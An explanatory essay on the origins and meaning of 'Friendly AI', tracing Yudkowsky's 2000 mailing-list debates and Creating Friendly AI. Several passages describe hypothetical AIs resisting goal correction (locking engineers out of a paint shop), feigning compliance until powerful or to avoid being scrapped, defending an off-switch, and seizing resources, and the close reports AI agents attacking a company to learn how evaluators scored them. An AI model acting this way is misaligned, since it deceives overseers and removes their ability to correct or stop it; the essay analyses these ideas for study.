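# "Friendly AI": what the phrase was meant to denote and why it met scepticism and confusion

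## What "Friendly AI" means and what a reader needs to know first

A Friendly AI, with a capital F, is an artificial intelligence whose actions benefit people and do not harm them, however capable it becomes. The phrase also refers to the study of how to build one. But in everyday English, a friendly AI is a program that is warm, patient or pleasant to talk to.

An AI system can be friendly in the ordinary sense without being friendly in the technical sense. Suppose a town hands its water supply to a system that chats with residents and remembers their birthdays, but pumps the aquifer dry to meet a delivery target. That system is friendly only in the ordinary sense. A system in the next town that answers complaints curtly and never thanks anybody, but keeps clean water running for thirty years, comes much closer to the technical meaning. Contributors to the Alignment Forum, a website for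 research on AI safety, make the same distinction. They write that a Friendly AI need not be "personable, compassionate, or fun to hang out with", and need not even be sentient.

The term comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American researcher and writer, born in 1979, who attended neither high school nor university. In 2000, he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small non-profit organisation, with Brian and Sabine Atkins. The institute used "Singularity" to mean the point at which someone creates an intelligence greater than the human kind. It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. MIRI says its founders wanted to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, but it now argues that the only reasonable course is to stop AI development until someone has worked out how to make such systems safe. The standard explanations of Friendly AI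 come largely from advocates, namely MIRI's staff and Nick Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher who has written with them.

Researchers no longer use "Friendly AI" as their standard term. According to the Alignment Forum, "AI alignment" replaced it from around 2015, and people argue about that name too.

### Superintelligence, self-improvement and goals

Much of the trouble with the phrase arose because its users had in mind machines very different from a household assistant. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, applied the term to any AI that can make real-world plans to pursue goals, including far more capable ones. A program that runs a city's traffic lights could qualify. But he advised designers to prepare for the most powerful case, reasoning that a bridge strong enough for tanks will also carry a minivan.

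The most powerful case is a superintelligence, which Bostrom (2003) defined in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* as an intellect far better than the best human brains in practically every field, including social skills. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, does not count because it could only play chess. The scientific community does not count either. It has done things no individual could, but it is not a single intellect, and nobody can hold a conversation with it. Social skills matter for the word "friendly" because a superintelligence could presumably be as charming as its plans required, so people could infer very little from its charm about what it was going to do.

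The usual explanation of how an AI might get that far is recursive self-improvement. Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014), in *Why We Need Friendly AI*, start from an AI that is as good as its makers at designing AI systems. It redesigns itself, which makes it a better designer, and then redesigns itself again.

Suppose, for illustration, that the first redesign takes a year and doubles the system's skill as a designer. If each further doubling needs the same amount of work, the next takes six months, the one after that three months, and the total never exceeds two years. But later improvements may well be harder to find. If each doubling needs twice the work of the one before, every doubling takes a year. If it needs four times the work, the doublings take one year, then two, then four. Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*,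 acknowledge that growing skill speeds up improvement and harder problems slow it down, and that the overall rate is hard to estimate. They still expect it to be high, partly because they think there may be a glut of hardware by the time anyone writes the right software. That is a judgement about which effect is stronger, and a reader can reasonably disagree.

In this literature, a system has a goal if its behaviour steers the world toward a particular state, even if the system feels nothing. Yudkowsky's simplest example is a thermostat holding a house at 73 degrees Fahrenheit. A more capable system has a model of how the world is and a description of how it should be, and it picks the actions that it predicts will lead from one to the other.

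Such a system pursues a supergoal for its own sake and a subgoal only because it leads to something else. To use Yudkowsky's example, putting a dry sponge in water is a subgoal of having a wet sponge. Having a wet sponge is probably a subgoal too, perhaps of washing the plates. Subgoals depend on beliefs, so if the plates turn out to be clean, there is no longer a reason to wet the sponge. A supergoal can't become pointless in this way because it doesn't serve a further goal.

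*What is Friendly AI?* (2001), a short introduction to the theory, uses the example of an AI that paints cars green in a factory to show why the difference could be dangerous. In a sensible design, green paint is a subgoal of making cars that people want, so when the factory decides on red, the AI changes colour. But if the programmers have made green cars the supergoal, the AI predicts that altering this goal will lead it to paint future cars red. Its present goal favours green cars, so it will act to prevent the alteration. An immature AI would have little success, but a very capable one might succeed. The text's remedy is to build an AI that treats its supergoals as probable rather than certain, as its best information so far about what the programmers meant, so that it takes a correction from them as new information. In Yudkowsky's own design, according to the Alignment Forum's *Creating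 Friendly AI*, Friendliness was the sole supergoal, and every other motive, including the drive to self-improvement, was justified only as a means to it.

The argument for caring about an AI's goals starts, roughly, from the claim that almost any final goal is easier to reach for a system that stays in existence, gathers resources and becomes more intelligent. Muehlhauser and Bostrom give the example of a machine built to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the prime numbers. The machine could use more computers and energy, but people depend on the same resources and would object to losing them, which makes them an obstacle. A superintelligence could override their objection. Muehlhauser and Bostrom compare humanity's bargaining power in that situation to that of chimpanzees facing humans. A superintelligence would also tend to keep its original goal, so its designers may get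 only one chance to choose it. Bostrom imagines one whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and which resists with all its might any attempt to change that goal. An unFriendly AI, meaning one whose actions harm people, may therefore bear them no ill will and just have other uses for the resources they depend on.

One objection is that a more intelligent machine might also be more moral. Muehlhauser and Bostrom answer that a search for effective plans works equally well for any goal, and that there are plenty of clever, immoral people. The point about planning is stronger, because the human example shows only that intelligence does not guarantee decency, and the two might still tend to go together. Another objection is that the makers could keep the machine locked up, with no access to the internet. But they would have to outwit a superhuman intelligence to contain it, and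 even if they succeeded, another team not far behind might be less careful. A reader who doubts any step in this argument, whether the speed of self-improvement, the independence of intelligence from morality or the permanence of the first goal, can understand Friendly AI fully and still have grounds to doubt that it is an urgent problem.

### Three senses of "Friendly"

Writers did not always use "Friendly", with a capital F, to mean the same thing. In what may be called the outcome sense, an AI is Friendly if what it does is good for people, however it comes to do it. The 2001 definition uses this sense. Yudkowsky explained that the term implied no "particular internal solution", such as a copy of the instincts behind human friendship. He said that even an AI that always chose the first option in alphabetical order would be entirely acceptable, if by some miracle this produced Friendly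 behaviour and continued to do so after the AI had rewritten itself. He did not expect this to happen because, as far as anyone knew, coherent behaviour required a mind that models the world and predicts the results of its actions. That is why much of the 2001 document is about goals, even though it defines Friendliness by behaviour.

In the motivation sense, an AI is Friendly because of its goals. Yudkowsky and colleagues defined Friendly AI in 2010 as AI "with benevolent motivations that are reliably stable under self-improvement". They focused on motivations because nobody can guarantee how an AI's dealings with the world will turn out. An engineer who inspects Deep Blue cannot tell whether it will beat Kasparov, but might be able to tell that it searches for winning positions rather than losing ones. They explained the stability of motives by analogy with Gandhi, who does not want to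 kill people and so would refuse a pill that would make him want to. By the same logic, an AI that cares about people and can foresee the effects of its own redesigns should reject any redesign that would make it stop caring. The argument depends heavily on that foresight, since the AI may have to make a million changes to its code without one catastrophic mistake.

The curt water system can illustrate how these senses differ. Suppose its supergoal is to pump as much water as possible, and it serves the town well only because the engineers would otherwise switch it off. Its conduct is Friendly so far, but its motivation is not, and the town will find this out when the engineers lose control of the switch. Yudkowsky and colleagues warned of this case, in which an unsafe AI imitates benevolence until it is powerful enough to stop pretending. The outcome sense gives the same verdict in the long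 run, because the 2001 definition covers an AI's conduct at every later level of ability. In practice, the senses differ in what an inspector could hope to check beforehand. The opposite mismatch is also possible. A system whose supergoal really is the residents' health might poison the water because of a false belief about chemistry.

In the manner sense, the everyday one, "friendly" describes how an AI behaves in conversation. None of these writers meant that, but they used the word's ordinary meaning to help explain their own. Yudkowsky wrote of behaviours that a human "would roughly call 'friendly'", and *What is Friendly AI?* includes "nice rather than hostile" in its definition, so it was somewhat understandable that a newcomer would picture a pleasant robot.

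"Friendliness" usually means the property that a Friendly AI has, but *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), a proposal about which goal to give such an AI, uses the word for the goal itself.

### Confusion, scepticism and dismissal

People who reacted badly to "Friendly AI" were reacting to different things. The full claim is that an AI far more capable than people is likely to harm them unless its designers give it the right goals, and that finding out how to do that deserves work now.

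A listener who replies, "But the assistant on my phone is already perfectly polite," is confused. She thinks the speaker's claim was about manners, so her reply doesn't address it. A plainer explanation would probably correct the misunderstanding.

Another says, "I agree that such a machine would be dangerous, but I don't believe a program can become smarter than its makers by redesigning itself for a few months, because each improvement will be harder to find than the last." This is scepticism, because he understands the claim and doubts one of its premises. Only an argument or evidence about that premise should change his mind.

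A third person laughs and says, "Friendly AI? It sounds like a children's cartoon. What's next on the agenda?" This is dismissal, because he ends the discussion over how the phrase sounds, before anyone can consider the claim. His reaction doesn't show whether he would have agreed with the claim or even understood it.

The distinction is useful in practice because changing the name should affect the three reactions differently. A better name should prevent much of the confusion. It may also get some people who would have laughed to listen, though others will find the new name just as silly, and some who listen will turn out to be sceptics. It should not persuade anyone who doubts that an AI could rapidly improve itself. If people who clearly understand the claim still raise an objection after the name changes, the old name probably didn't cause it.

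Real reactions are harder to sort than these invented ones, because the same words can express confusion or scepticism, and it would take a further question to find out which the speaker meant. Take the remark "A machine has no feelings, so it can't be anybody's friend, and the whole project is hopeless." As an objection to the 2001 definition, it is confused, since that definition concerned effects on people and did not require a machine to feel anything. But the speaker may mean that only a creature with feelings would go on helping people once it no longer had to. She would then be denying that a machine without feelings can have stable benevolent motives, which is a central objection to Friendly AI in the motivation sense.

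## The origin of the phrase: mailing-list debates of 2000 and "Creating Friendly AI" (2001)

The phrase "Friendly AI" grew out of an argument on the Extropians mailing list, an email forum for people who hoped technology would let humans live much longer and think much better. In early September 2000, a member who called himself Zero Powers wrote that he knew why people would want an AI to be friendly, but asked why the AI would want to be friendly to people. His question became the title of the discussion. He imagined himself as the AI and decided he would feel exploited if far lesser minds kept bringing him their "puny, little problems" when he could be out exploring.

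Yudkowsky replied on 5 September that Powers would feel this way because he was an evolved human whose ancestors had needed to detect cheats and avoid exploitation. He said nobody could infer from those feelings what a superintelligence would do. He added that if all supergoals are ultimately arbitrary, a superintelligence should do what people ask "for lack of anything better to do". This argument was weak, because a machine with no reason to prefer any goal would have no reason to obey people.

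Yudkowsky gave a better answer two days later, after another member, Jon Reeves, asked instead why an AI would want to be unfriendly, when exterminating or enslaving billions of people would take so much time and energy. Yudkowsky agreed that it would have no such motive, but worried that it might see no particular difference between people and other matter, and use people "for spare parts". If an AI did have the goal of being friendly to humans, he said, it would be because "the programming team put it there".

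Reeves had made a natural mistake. In ordinary English the opposite of friendly is hostile, so a person who hears of an unfriendly AI pictures an enemy and asks what its grievance is. The Singularity Institute didn't help matters the following May, when it offered "hostile" as another word for "unFriendly" in *What is Friendly AI?*

Other members understood the claim and disagreed with it. One, who signed himself J. R., predicted that an AI's greater intelligence would bring "greater compassion, and therefore greater sanity", and accused the pessimists of projecting their own callousness onto the machine. He doubted the premise that an AI could be highly intelligent without being moral. Jason Joel Thompson asked whether a superior intelligence wouldn't get round anything that limited it. Yudkowsky replied that Thompson was confusing supergoals with subgoals. Once an AI is intelligent enough,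 programmers can tell it what to do but not how to do it. It may well get round a rule about methods that obstructs its ends, but it has no motive to get round the ends themselves.

By 24 September Yudkowsky was complaining that he had been explaining this for weeks and nobody bothered with the distinction. Samantha Atkins, another member, told him that the leader of such a project had to learn to reach people, if only so they wouldn't lynch him or shut him down. He answered that he needed only "a finite and rather small number of human beings" to understand, and that most of them would do so on the first try. He wished he knew more about dealing with people but no longer gave it as high a priority. He probably wasn't thinking much about how a name would strike strangers.

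### The capital letter, and the first complaint about it

Four days later, Yudkowsky (2000) posted *Frontiers of Friendly AI*, the earliest known post to use "Friendly AI" with a capital F, though older ones may exist. He gave the list two examples of problems he thought worth discussing. In one, Friendliness is an AI's supergoal, and chess, programming and everything else it does are subgoals. The best way to play chess is the same whether the player's purpose is kind or hostile, so the AI will learn a great deal about chess and almost nothing about Friendliness, which will stay "crystalline and brittle" at the top of the system. Yudkowsky asked whether a later, far more intelligent version would give priority to the parts that had developed more through experience.

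The other problem, which the car-painting example would later illustrate, was how programmers could get an AI to let them correct a mistake in its goals. As a bonus question, he asked how anyone might catch an AI that had worked out that it must resist correction in secret. He wanted the solution to be a basic feature of the design rather than a set of ad hoc patches, because nobody could think of every patch in advance.

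On 1 October, Eugene Leitl asked Yudkowsky to "please stop using that 'Friendly' thing", because it meant different things to different people. He wrote that a child molester thinks he is being very friendly to the child. If Yudkowsky wanted to use an AI to impose his own concept on everyone else, Leitl argued, he should be open about it and call it "Eliezer-Friendly". Leitl also advised against the word "goals", which he associated with an obsolete style of AI research and thought people might misunderstand.

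Leitl made the earliest known complaint about the word "friendly". He had noticed that it describes a relation, so its meaning depends on who is judging. A speaker can say "Friendly AI" without specifying whose view of people's good the machine is to serve, and Leitl thought the pleasant word concealed this omission. A different name might have exposed the problem sooner, but it would not have solved it. His complaint doesn't fit neatly under confusion or dismissal, because he understood that the word didn't refer to the machine's manners, and he argued with the idea at length.

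### Minsky's example and Broderick's buggy

By late October others had taken up the phrase. On the 24th, Brian Atkins, who had founded the institute with Yudkowsky, wrote of "the all important friendly AI issue". In the discussion that followed, he mentioned that Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, had attended a talk by Yudkowsky on the subject at a gathering of the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology group.

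Yudkowsky recalled Minsky saying that an AI asked to solve the Goldbach conjecture (that every even number above two is the sum of two primes) might kill everyone to stop them interfering with its work. Yudkowsky judged Minsky to be "still at the subgoal-stomping-on-a-supergoal stage" and dismissed him unless something new turned up.

The judgement makes sense only on Yudkowsky's assumptions. His AI's purpose was to benefit people, and it would solve the conjecture only as a subgoal, because somebody wanted it solved. If it killed people to get a proof, the subgoal would have overridden the purpose it served, which a sound goal system wouldn't allow. But a machine whose final goal is the proof has no further purpose to override, so the story makes sense for such a machine. On that reading, Minsky's example is an argument for Friendly AI. Yudkowsky gave the wording only approximately, so it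 is hard to know which kind of machine Minsky meant.

Yudkowsky told a similar story in *Creating Friendly AI* the next year, attributing it to an unnamed sceptic and replacing Goldbach's conjecture with the Riemann hypothesis. This time the AI exterminates humanity while turning the solar system into computing hardware. He observed that the story alarms people only because they already know that this would be unfriendly behaviour. If an AI could fully understand whatever lets people make that judgement, there might be no need to compromise. An AI could understand the judgement without acting on it, and much of the book is about how to get from one to the other. Muehlhauser and Bostrom were still using the Riemann example in 2014.

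The writer Damien Broderick doubted that the idea would appeal to established AI researchers. He guessed that they would find it "precipitate", as if the designers of a horse and buggy were fitting a windshield strong enough to go through the sound barrier, but stressed that he didn't hold that view himself. Yudkowsky replied only, "The day they build a self-improving horse and buggy..."

This objection is about timing, and someone who fully understands Friendly AI can still raise it. The joke contains one answer, that a machine able to improve itself might go from buggy to jet before anyone could refit the windshield. But this assumes rapid self-improvement, which is one of the things an AI researcher would have doubted. *What is Friendly AI?* gives a more practical reply by analogy with the Y2K bug. Storing years as four digits takes a programmer almost no effort if planned in advance,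 but changing to it later takes a great deal of work. By the same reasoning, if a project's goal system can treat its goals as uncertain, it should probably do so from the start, however primitive the program.

Yudkowsky also wrote of Eurisko, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat that modified its own methods. He thought it had had only a tiny chance of becoming a superintelligence, but nobody could have known that the chance was zero, and nothing in the program would have made the superintelligence friendly. He compared this with the Manhattan Project, where physicists took seriously a chance, allegedly put at three in a million, that a nuclear test would ignite the atmosphere. Three of them wrote a paper working through the calculation. As far as he knew, no one had considered Eurisko a risk.

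### Who thought of it?

On 6 November 2000, Yudkowsky admitted to the list that he used to be "somewhat cavalier" about Friendly AI, mostly because he had taken objective morality as his default assumption. If moral facts exist and any sufficiently intelligent being will discover and act on them, nobody needs to give a superintelligence good goals. He said he had got over this and was writing a section on Friendly AI for a longer paper.

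In November 1998, Nick Bostrom told the list that Yudkowsky expected the world after the singularity to "take care of itself", whereas Bostrom thought several outcomes were possible and human choices might decide between them. The following month, Yudkowsky maintained that if some course of action was objectively moral, superintelligences would be bound by the same reasoning as everyone else. Bostrom was "not at all certain that being superintelligent implies being moral". He pointed to clever but wicked humans, an example he and Muehlhauser used again in 2014.

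On 7 December, Bostrom accepted that he was proposing to build in a moral system with a particular set of values. He thought a superintelligence could work out what people meant by words like "good" and how they intended to apply them. Yudkowsky had called this "exactly the wrong answer". As late as February 1999, Yudkowsky doubted that superintelligences would have goals, and Bostrom explained to him that intelligent behaviour means purposeful action.

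The central idea of Friendly AI is that somebody has to choose a superintelligence's values, because intelligence won't supply them. Bostrom argued for this well before Yudkowsky accepted it. That may be why Arbital, a reference site on AI alignment that Yudkowsky wrote much of, calls Bostrom "secretly the inventor of Friendly AI". The site doesn't explain the line, which could be a joke. Yudkowsky did not say in November 2000 who or what had changed his mind.

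The evidence suggests that the name did not come from Bostrom. No known post of his uses "Friendly AI" before September 2000. Powers asked about a friendly AI in the everyday sense, and Yudkowsky seems to have adopted the adjective, capitalized it and made it a technical term within about three weeks. If so, people on the list had already been using the word in its ordinary sense, to talk about how a machine would feel towards them, before it became a technical term.

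### What the book defined, and what it ruled out

*Creating Friendly AI* began as "a small subpaper" that Yudkowsky meant to write during a short break from a larger paper, *Coding a Transhuman AI*. The draft he circulated in April 2001 was 740 kilobytes, more than twice the size of the rest of *Coding a Transhuman AI*. He asked readers to check its FAQ before sending comments, because he had already heard quite a few of them. Version 1.0 followed on 15 June.

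*Creating Friendly AI* judges an AI by what it does and leaves the mechanism open, so a Friendly AI need not contain a copy of human friendship instincts. But Yudkowsky called the relevant machinery a "Friendship system" and the people who would build it "Friendship programmers", so readers who had been told not to imagine a friend repeatedly met the word "friendship".

He ruled out two kinds of solution: those that depend on the AI having limited intelligence and those that depend on it believing something false. Such solutions might work well for a while, but they would fail once the AI became intelligent enough. He also thought it safer to assume that nobody could restrain the AI by force.

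The ban on deception applies even to small exaggerations. Suppose the programmers tell the AI that they are 99% sure of each of a hundred statements, and it finds that only 95 are true. It will learn to read their "99%" as 95%, so they gain nothing by overstating their confidence. A deliberate lie would do far more damage, because the AI would have to consider that they might also have lied about how to detect lies and whether to trust them.

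Yudkowsky remarked that twenty futurists would give twenty answers to the question of what counts as benefiting people. In the book he assumed "volition-based Friendliness", under which an AI avoids causing pain, death or alteration that a person hasn't consented to, tries to prevent such things, and otherwise tries to give people what they ask for. But he considered this a small part of the job, and thought that listing prohibitions was "worse than useless" without a theory of how an AI would learn what is Friendly and why it would want to. Any AI clever enough to be dangerous would already be good at learning, so the problem specific to Friendly AI was how to make it want to learn what is Friendly.

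"Creating Friendly AI" illustrates Yudkowsky's fear with an imaginary conversation. A programmer tells an AI to love its mommy and daddy, and the AI concludes that it should turn the universe into copies of the programmer. The programmer protests that this isn't what love means, but the AI's goal is now to make copies, so it resists the correction, as the green-car AI would. The programmer tries again with an AI whose real goal is to keep him satisfied with its goals. It offers to rewire his brain to make him as satisfied as possible, and when he objects, it replies that he soon won't mind.

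### Goals as guesses

Yudkowsky's first remedy was to make the AI's supergoals uncertain. He called this "external reference semantics", because the AI treats its stated goal as a possibly mistaken description of something outside itself.

Suppose an AI's fixed goal is to have as many green cars as possible, and the factory tells it to paint the next 100 cars red. Complying would produce no green cars. Resisting, say by locking the engineers out of the paint shop, has a 10% chance of producing 100 green cars, or 10 on average, so the AI resists. It would also resist if the chance were 1%.

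Now suppose its goal is to paint the cars whatever colour its makers really want. It used to think they wanted green, but the order has left it 95% confident that they want red. If it paints all 100 cars red, it will satisfy them on 95 cars on average. If it refuses and paints them green, that average is 5, so it complies. It would still comply if resistance had only a 10% chance of success. The cars would then probably end up red anyway, so resisting would satisfy its makers on an average of 86 cars, which is still fewer than 95.

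The AI's 95% confidence in red depends on what it believed before the order and how it thinks its makers choose their orders. An AI that had heard rumours of a change might have thought red and green equally likely just before the order. If it also believes that its makers are nineteen times as likely to order red when they want red as when they want green, the order raises its confidence in red to 19 in 20. An AI that thought its makers gave orders at random would learn nothing from the order. An AI that suspected an intruder of sending it might come to think green more likely than red, and would then refuse.

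The first calculation also assumes that the green-car AI has nothing to lose if its resistance fails. If it knew that the factory would scrap it after a failed revolt, but would otherwise go back to green after these 100 cars and let it paint another 1,000, then compliance would be worth 1,000 green cars and resistance only 110. It would do as it was told and wait, and an engineer watching the paint shop could not tell it apart from the AI that cared what its makers wanted.

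Yudkowsky worked through a numerical example in which an AI is 90% sure that an action, X, is Friendly and waits to hear what a programmer says about it. He imagined 100,000 possible worlds and divided them as follows.

| | Programmer calls X Friendly | Programmer calls X unFriendly | Programmer is silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| X is Friendly | 72,000 | 9 | 17,991 |
| X is unFriendly | 100 | 9,000 | 900 |

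If the programmer calls X Friendly, the AI can ignore every world outside the first column. X is Friendly in 72,000 of the 72,100 worlds that remain, so the AI's confidence that X is Friendly rises to 99.86%. If the programmer calls X unFriendly, the AI becomes 99.90% sure that X is unFriendly, even though it started with the opposite opinion. Silence raises its confidence that X is Friendly slightly, to 95.24%, because this programmer is more likely to speak up about bad actions than about good ones.

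With these figures, a few typed words could overturn a strong belief about what is good. The result depends on the AI accepting that programmers know what is Friendly, which it would accept at first because programmers had told it so. Yudkowsky acknowledged that this was circular, but he thought the circularity was harmless as long as the programmers really were reliable, and unavoidable when teaching anything to any intelligent being.

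The AI must also treat the programmer's words as evidence about Friendliness, not as the goal itself. Otherwise it could satisfy its goal by forging the words, or by changing its own record of what "Friendliness" means to something easier. Yudkowsky's slogan for this was "The map is not the territory." Forging the words or changing the record wouldn't change what Friendliness is, so an AI pursuing Friendliness itself would have no reason to do either.

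He saw, however, that there is a limit to what uncertainty can do. A superintelligence might know its makers so well that it could predict everything they would ever say to it, and it would then learn nothing new from their actual words. If it had misunderstood what kind of thing Friendliness is, it would already have expected their protests and would have no reason to stop. Arbital later devoted a page to this difficulty, on "why moral uncertainty doesn't stop an AI from defending its off-switch".

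### Learning the reasons

An AI that knows only that its programmers are good sources on Friendliness can't tell where they got their information. Yudkowsky next added "shaper/anchor semantics", which was meant to let the AI find this out, so that it could predict the programmers' answers to new questions and catch their mistakes.

He began with a traffic system whose programmers tell it, one car at a time, to get each car to its destination at 40 miles an hour. After several thousand such instructions, the system would probably predict 40 for the next car before being told. If a programmer then said 39, but with almost no confidence, the system would still rate 40 as more likely, because it has begun, very slightly, to infer what lies behind the instructions.

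A "shaper" is one of the causes of a person's moral opinions. Yudkowsky used the example of a proposal that an AI should give half as much weight to the wishes of people whose surnames begin with P. Most readers would reject it at once and, if pressed, say that all people count equally. That belief comes from a more general expectation that people should be treated differently only if there is a relevant difference between them. Both the belief and the expectation are shapers, and an AI that had learned them could reject the proposal without being told anything about surnames.

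It could also correct an opinion. In an invented example, a programmer tells the AI it would be wrong to run trains through a town at night. The AI discovers that she thinks so because she cares about people's sleep and believes the trains are loud, but the trains are nearly silent. The AI keeps her concern for sleep, corrects her belief about the noise, and concludes that the trains may run, contrary to what she said.

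People often can't give all their reasons for an opinion. An "anchor" marks an opinion whose causes the AI doesn't fully know, as when a programmer says that something seems like a bad idea but she isn't sure why. If the one argument she offers is fallacious, the AI considers that the opinion may have had a better reason behind it and looks for that reason, rather than discarding the opinion. Yudkowsky warned programmers against attaching anchors to everything that made them nervous, since the AI would correctly infer that the anchors came from nervousness.

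All of this could still fail if the design itself was wrong, including the part that makes the AI look for shapers. Yudkowsky's answer was "causal validity semantics", in which the AI regards its whole goal system, code included, as the product of a chain of causes that began with what its programmers were trying to do. He compared this to how someone who means to type "friendly" and sees "frqendly" deletes the q, because it wasn't part of the plan. In the same way, an AI that finds a bug in its goals, or a flaw in the theory its programmers were following, should see a break between their intention and the result, and repair it. If the programmers came to regret causal validity semantics as well, the AI should ideally help them replace that too.

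In the imaginary conversation about mommy and daddy, an AI with this addition accepts the correction immediately because it understands that its goals were supposed to come from what a sane programmer wants, but by then it has already transformed the Midwest. In the final version, the AI has learned from earlier errors that waiting ten seconds does little harm if it is right and prevents great harm if it is wrong, so it asks first whether the programmer really meant the whole universe.

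Yudkowsky's rule was that effects can't have greater validity than their causes, which gives the AI a reason to distrust a goal that came from a typing error. The rule's weakness is that the programmers' intentions also have causes, which run back through evolution to chemicals that had no intentions. Applied strictly, the rule would invalidate everything, including any reason for following it. Yudkowsky proposed that the system as a whole should judge its parts, much as human philosophers use their existing opinions to revise those opinions, but admitted he was "still slightly shaky on this part".

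### The "actual definition"

"Creating Friendly AI" gives its first definition on page 2. A section called "The Actual Definition of Friendliness" begins on page 177, with an instruction to readers who have jumped straight to it to go back and read the rest.

Yudkowsky divided what makes up a person into three layers. The "panhuman" layer contains the complex mental equipment practically everyone shares. The "Gaussian" layer contains abilities and strengths of emotion, which vary from person to person along a bell curve. The "personality" layer contains beliefs, memories and everything else people pick up individually. In his view, a Friendly AI's values should ultimately rest on the panhuman and Gaussian layers of humanity, with nothing left over from its programmer's personality. Two teams with very different opinions should then arrive at the same AI.

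To find those values, he imagined laying everyone's shared preferences on top of one another. Selfish preferences would mostly cancel out, because each person's selfishness favours someone different. Altruistic ones would add up because they point the same way, and he compared the result to a laser beam. The majority would settle a basic sense of fairness. If 95% of people think an even split is fair, the 5% who each think they should have the entire solar system would not change the result. The result had to be at least as definite as human intuitions already are, but it didn't require perfect agreement. He guessed that 95% of people would agree that exterminating humanity to solve the Riemann hypothesis is unFriendly.

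This is in effect a reply to Leitl, whether or not Yudkowsky had him in mind. "Friendly" would no longer mean friendly by Eliezer's standards, and the child molester's opinion of his own conduct would cancel out when everyone's preferences were added together. But this works only for preferences that each favour one person. If people everywhere tend to favour their own group, those preferences cancel when the groups are of equal size, but when one group is much larger than the others, its partiality strongly affects the result. Yudkowsky could say that a widely shared principle of equal treatment would correct this. Whether it would is an empirical question about what humans have in common, and the book offers no evidence on it. He replaced this part of the theory with coherent extrapolated volition in 2004.

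Even well-informed people found it hard to say briefly what Yudkowsky meant. In July 2001 Anders Sandberg, a Swedish researcher who posted regularly on the list, mentioned "pre-programmed friendliness", and Yudkowsky said he wished people would stop using the word "programmed" for this. Sandberg asked what else to call it when the makers of an AI deliberately set friendliness as its supergoal. Yudkowsky answered that a Friendly AI was supposed to absorb the way humans develop and correct their goals, not just the goals one human had at one time. He suggested "Friendly AI" or, more technically, "CFAI-architecture Friendly AI", after the initials of "Creating Friendly AI".

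Sandberg's description fairly summarised what Yudkowsky had told Reeves ten months before, that the programming team would put the goal there. It had since become inaccurate because the theory had changed but its name had not. "Friendly AI" could now mean either an AI that behaved well or an AI built according to one particular and very intricate plan, and readers could not tell which from the phrase alone.

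### How much work it would be

In 2001, Yudkowsky predicted that even a project racing towards superintelligence would spend at most a tenth as many programmer-hours on Friendliness as on the rest of the AI, because "there isn't that much to be done" by comparison. He reasoned that programmers only had to supply the structure that made an AI want to learn what is Friendly. The AI would then do most of the learning with its general intelligence, which they had to build anyway. On this view, a careless project would not be much faster than a careful one.

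He qualified this. Friendly AI might require deep understanding, even if it didn't require much typing. And if computers became so powerful that people could produce an AI by something like artificial evolution, with little understanding of how it worked, Friendliness could become the larger part of the job. In that case, he thought, humanity might survive competition among ten leading projects, but not among a hundred.

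In September 2000, Yudkowsky told the list that he expected the entire AI project to cost less than a typical large corporation had spent on the Y2K bug. About forty minutes later, he wrote that he "could be big-time wrong about this" and that "expect" was probably too strong a word.

Yudkowsky is similarly cautious in the book. He described his conclusion that a Friendly AI could handle any moral problem a human could handle as recent and "still very tentative", and said he wouldn't be the least surprised if it needed correction. He presented his 2004 proposal as an update to the part of the theory that describes what Friendliness is, which formally left the machinery for learning it in place. Arbital's account of the work involved is less optimistic. One entry, headed "Aligning an AGI adds significant development time", attributes the added time to extra code, extra testing and not being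 able to do everything the fastest way. AGI here means an AI with general abilities like a human's.

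## Films and Asimov's laws: how fiction shaped the way the phrase was heard

The founders of Friendly AI took examples of unFriendly AI from films. Yudkowsky wrote in 2001 that an AI that behaves like the "agents" in *The Matrix*, or like Skynet in *Terminator 2*, is "obviously unFriendly". *What is Friendly AI?* uses the same films as examples, but adds that Hollywood has "gotten it all wrong" about both benevolent and hostile AIs.

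The examples were convenient because most readers knew the films. In the Terminator series, a military computer called Skynet starts a nuclear war and sends robots to kill the survivors. In *The Matrix*, machines keep people in capsules and feed them a simulated world. The 2001 definition is based on what an AI does, so Skynet and the machines in *The Matrix* both plainly count as unFriendly. But a reader who learns the word from Skynet also comes to associate it with metal skeletons and a war between two armies, and then has to unlearn those associations.

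Yudkowsky predicted that if the idea spread that AI is evil, it would probably interfere with his institute's efforts to teach researchers about Friendly AI and with any attempt to explain to others how an AI might think.

### Hatred and rebellion

Stories about rebellious machines are older than the computer. In *R.U.R.*, the 1920 play by Karel Čapek that introduced the word "robot", artificial workers rise up and destroy their masters. Later machine villains often explain their motives. In *The Matrix*, an agent compares humanity to the dinosaurs and declares it obsolete.

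Yudkowsky thought a resentful AI was "outright silly". He had already told Zero Powers on the mailing list that people resent exploitation because of how their ancestors evolved. He now added that such complicated emotional machinery would not appear in a program unless somebody put it there.

To show how much people take for granted, he imagined someone punching a young AI in the nose. The AI might conclude only that it should stand somewhere else next time. With a little more experience of people, it might ask whether the punch was necessary, and whether it ought to be punching itself every so often. Once it has worked out that the attacker meant to damage it, it might ask him to change his goals so that he no longer wants to. Hitting back is much less obvious, because hurting the attacker is worth nothing to the AI in itself. It would first have to understand that retaliation can change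 how people behave later.

An AI with no desire for revenge can still kill people. Yudkowsky described a traffic controller whose final goal is to keep traffic moving, and which starts running over pedestrians because this lets the cars go faster. It is an ordinary traffic controller "to whom it has never occurred that running over pedestrians is bad", rather than a fanatic who has weighed people against traffic. An inspector who expects a rebellion would look for signs of anger in this system and find none. He might also suppose that the machine will behave if people treat it well, but it will keep running over pedestrians unless somebody changes its goal.

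The argument has aged in one respect, because Yudkowsky assumed that programmers would build an AI's mind deliberately and that it would lack any emotion they didn't add. Today's language models learn by predicting text that people wrote, and they can produce an angry reply although nobody designed them to be angry. Yudkowsky foresaw that an AI would read the internet and find countless hints that humans punch back, but he thought knowing this was very different from wanting to do it. It is harder to be sure of that difference in a system that learns by imitation. Still, a system can do damage without a grudge. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, concluded in August 2026 that the main goal of AI agents which had attacked another company seemed to be learning how their evaluators scored them.

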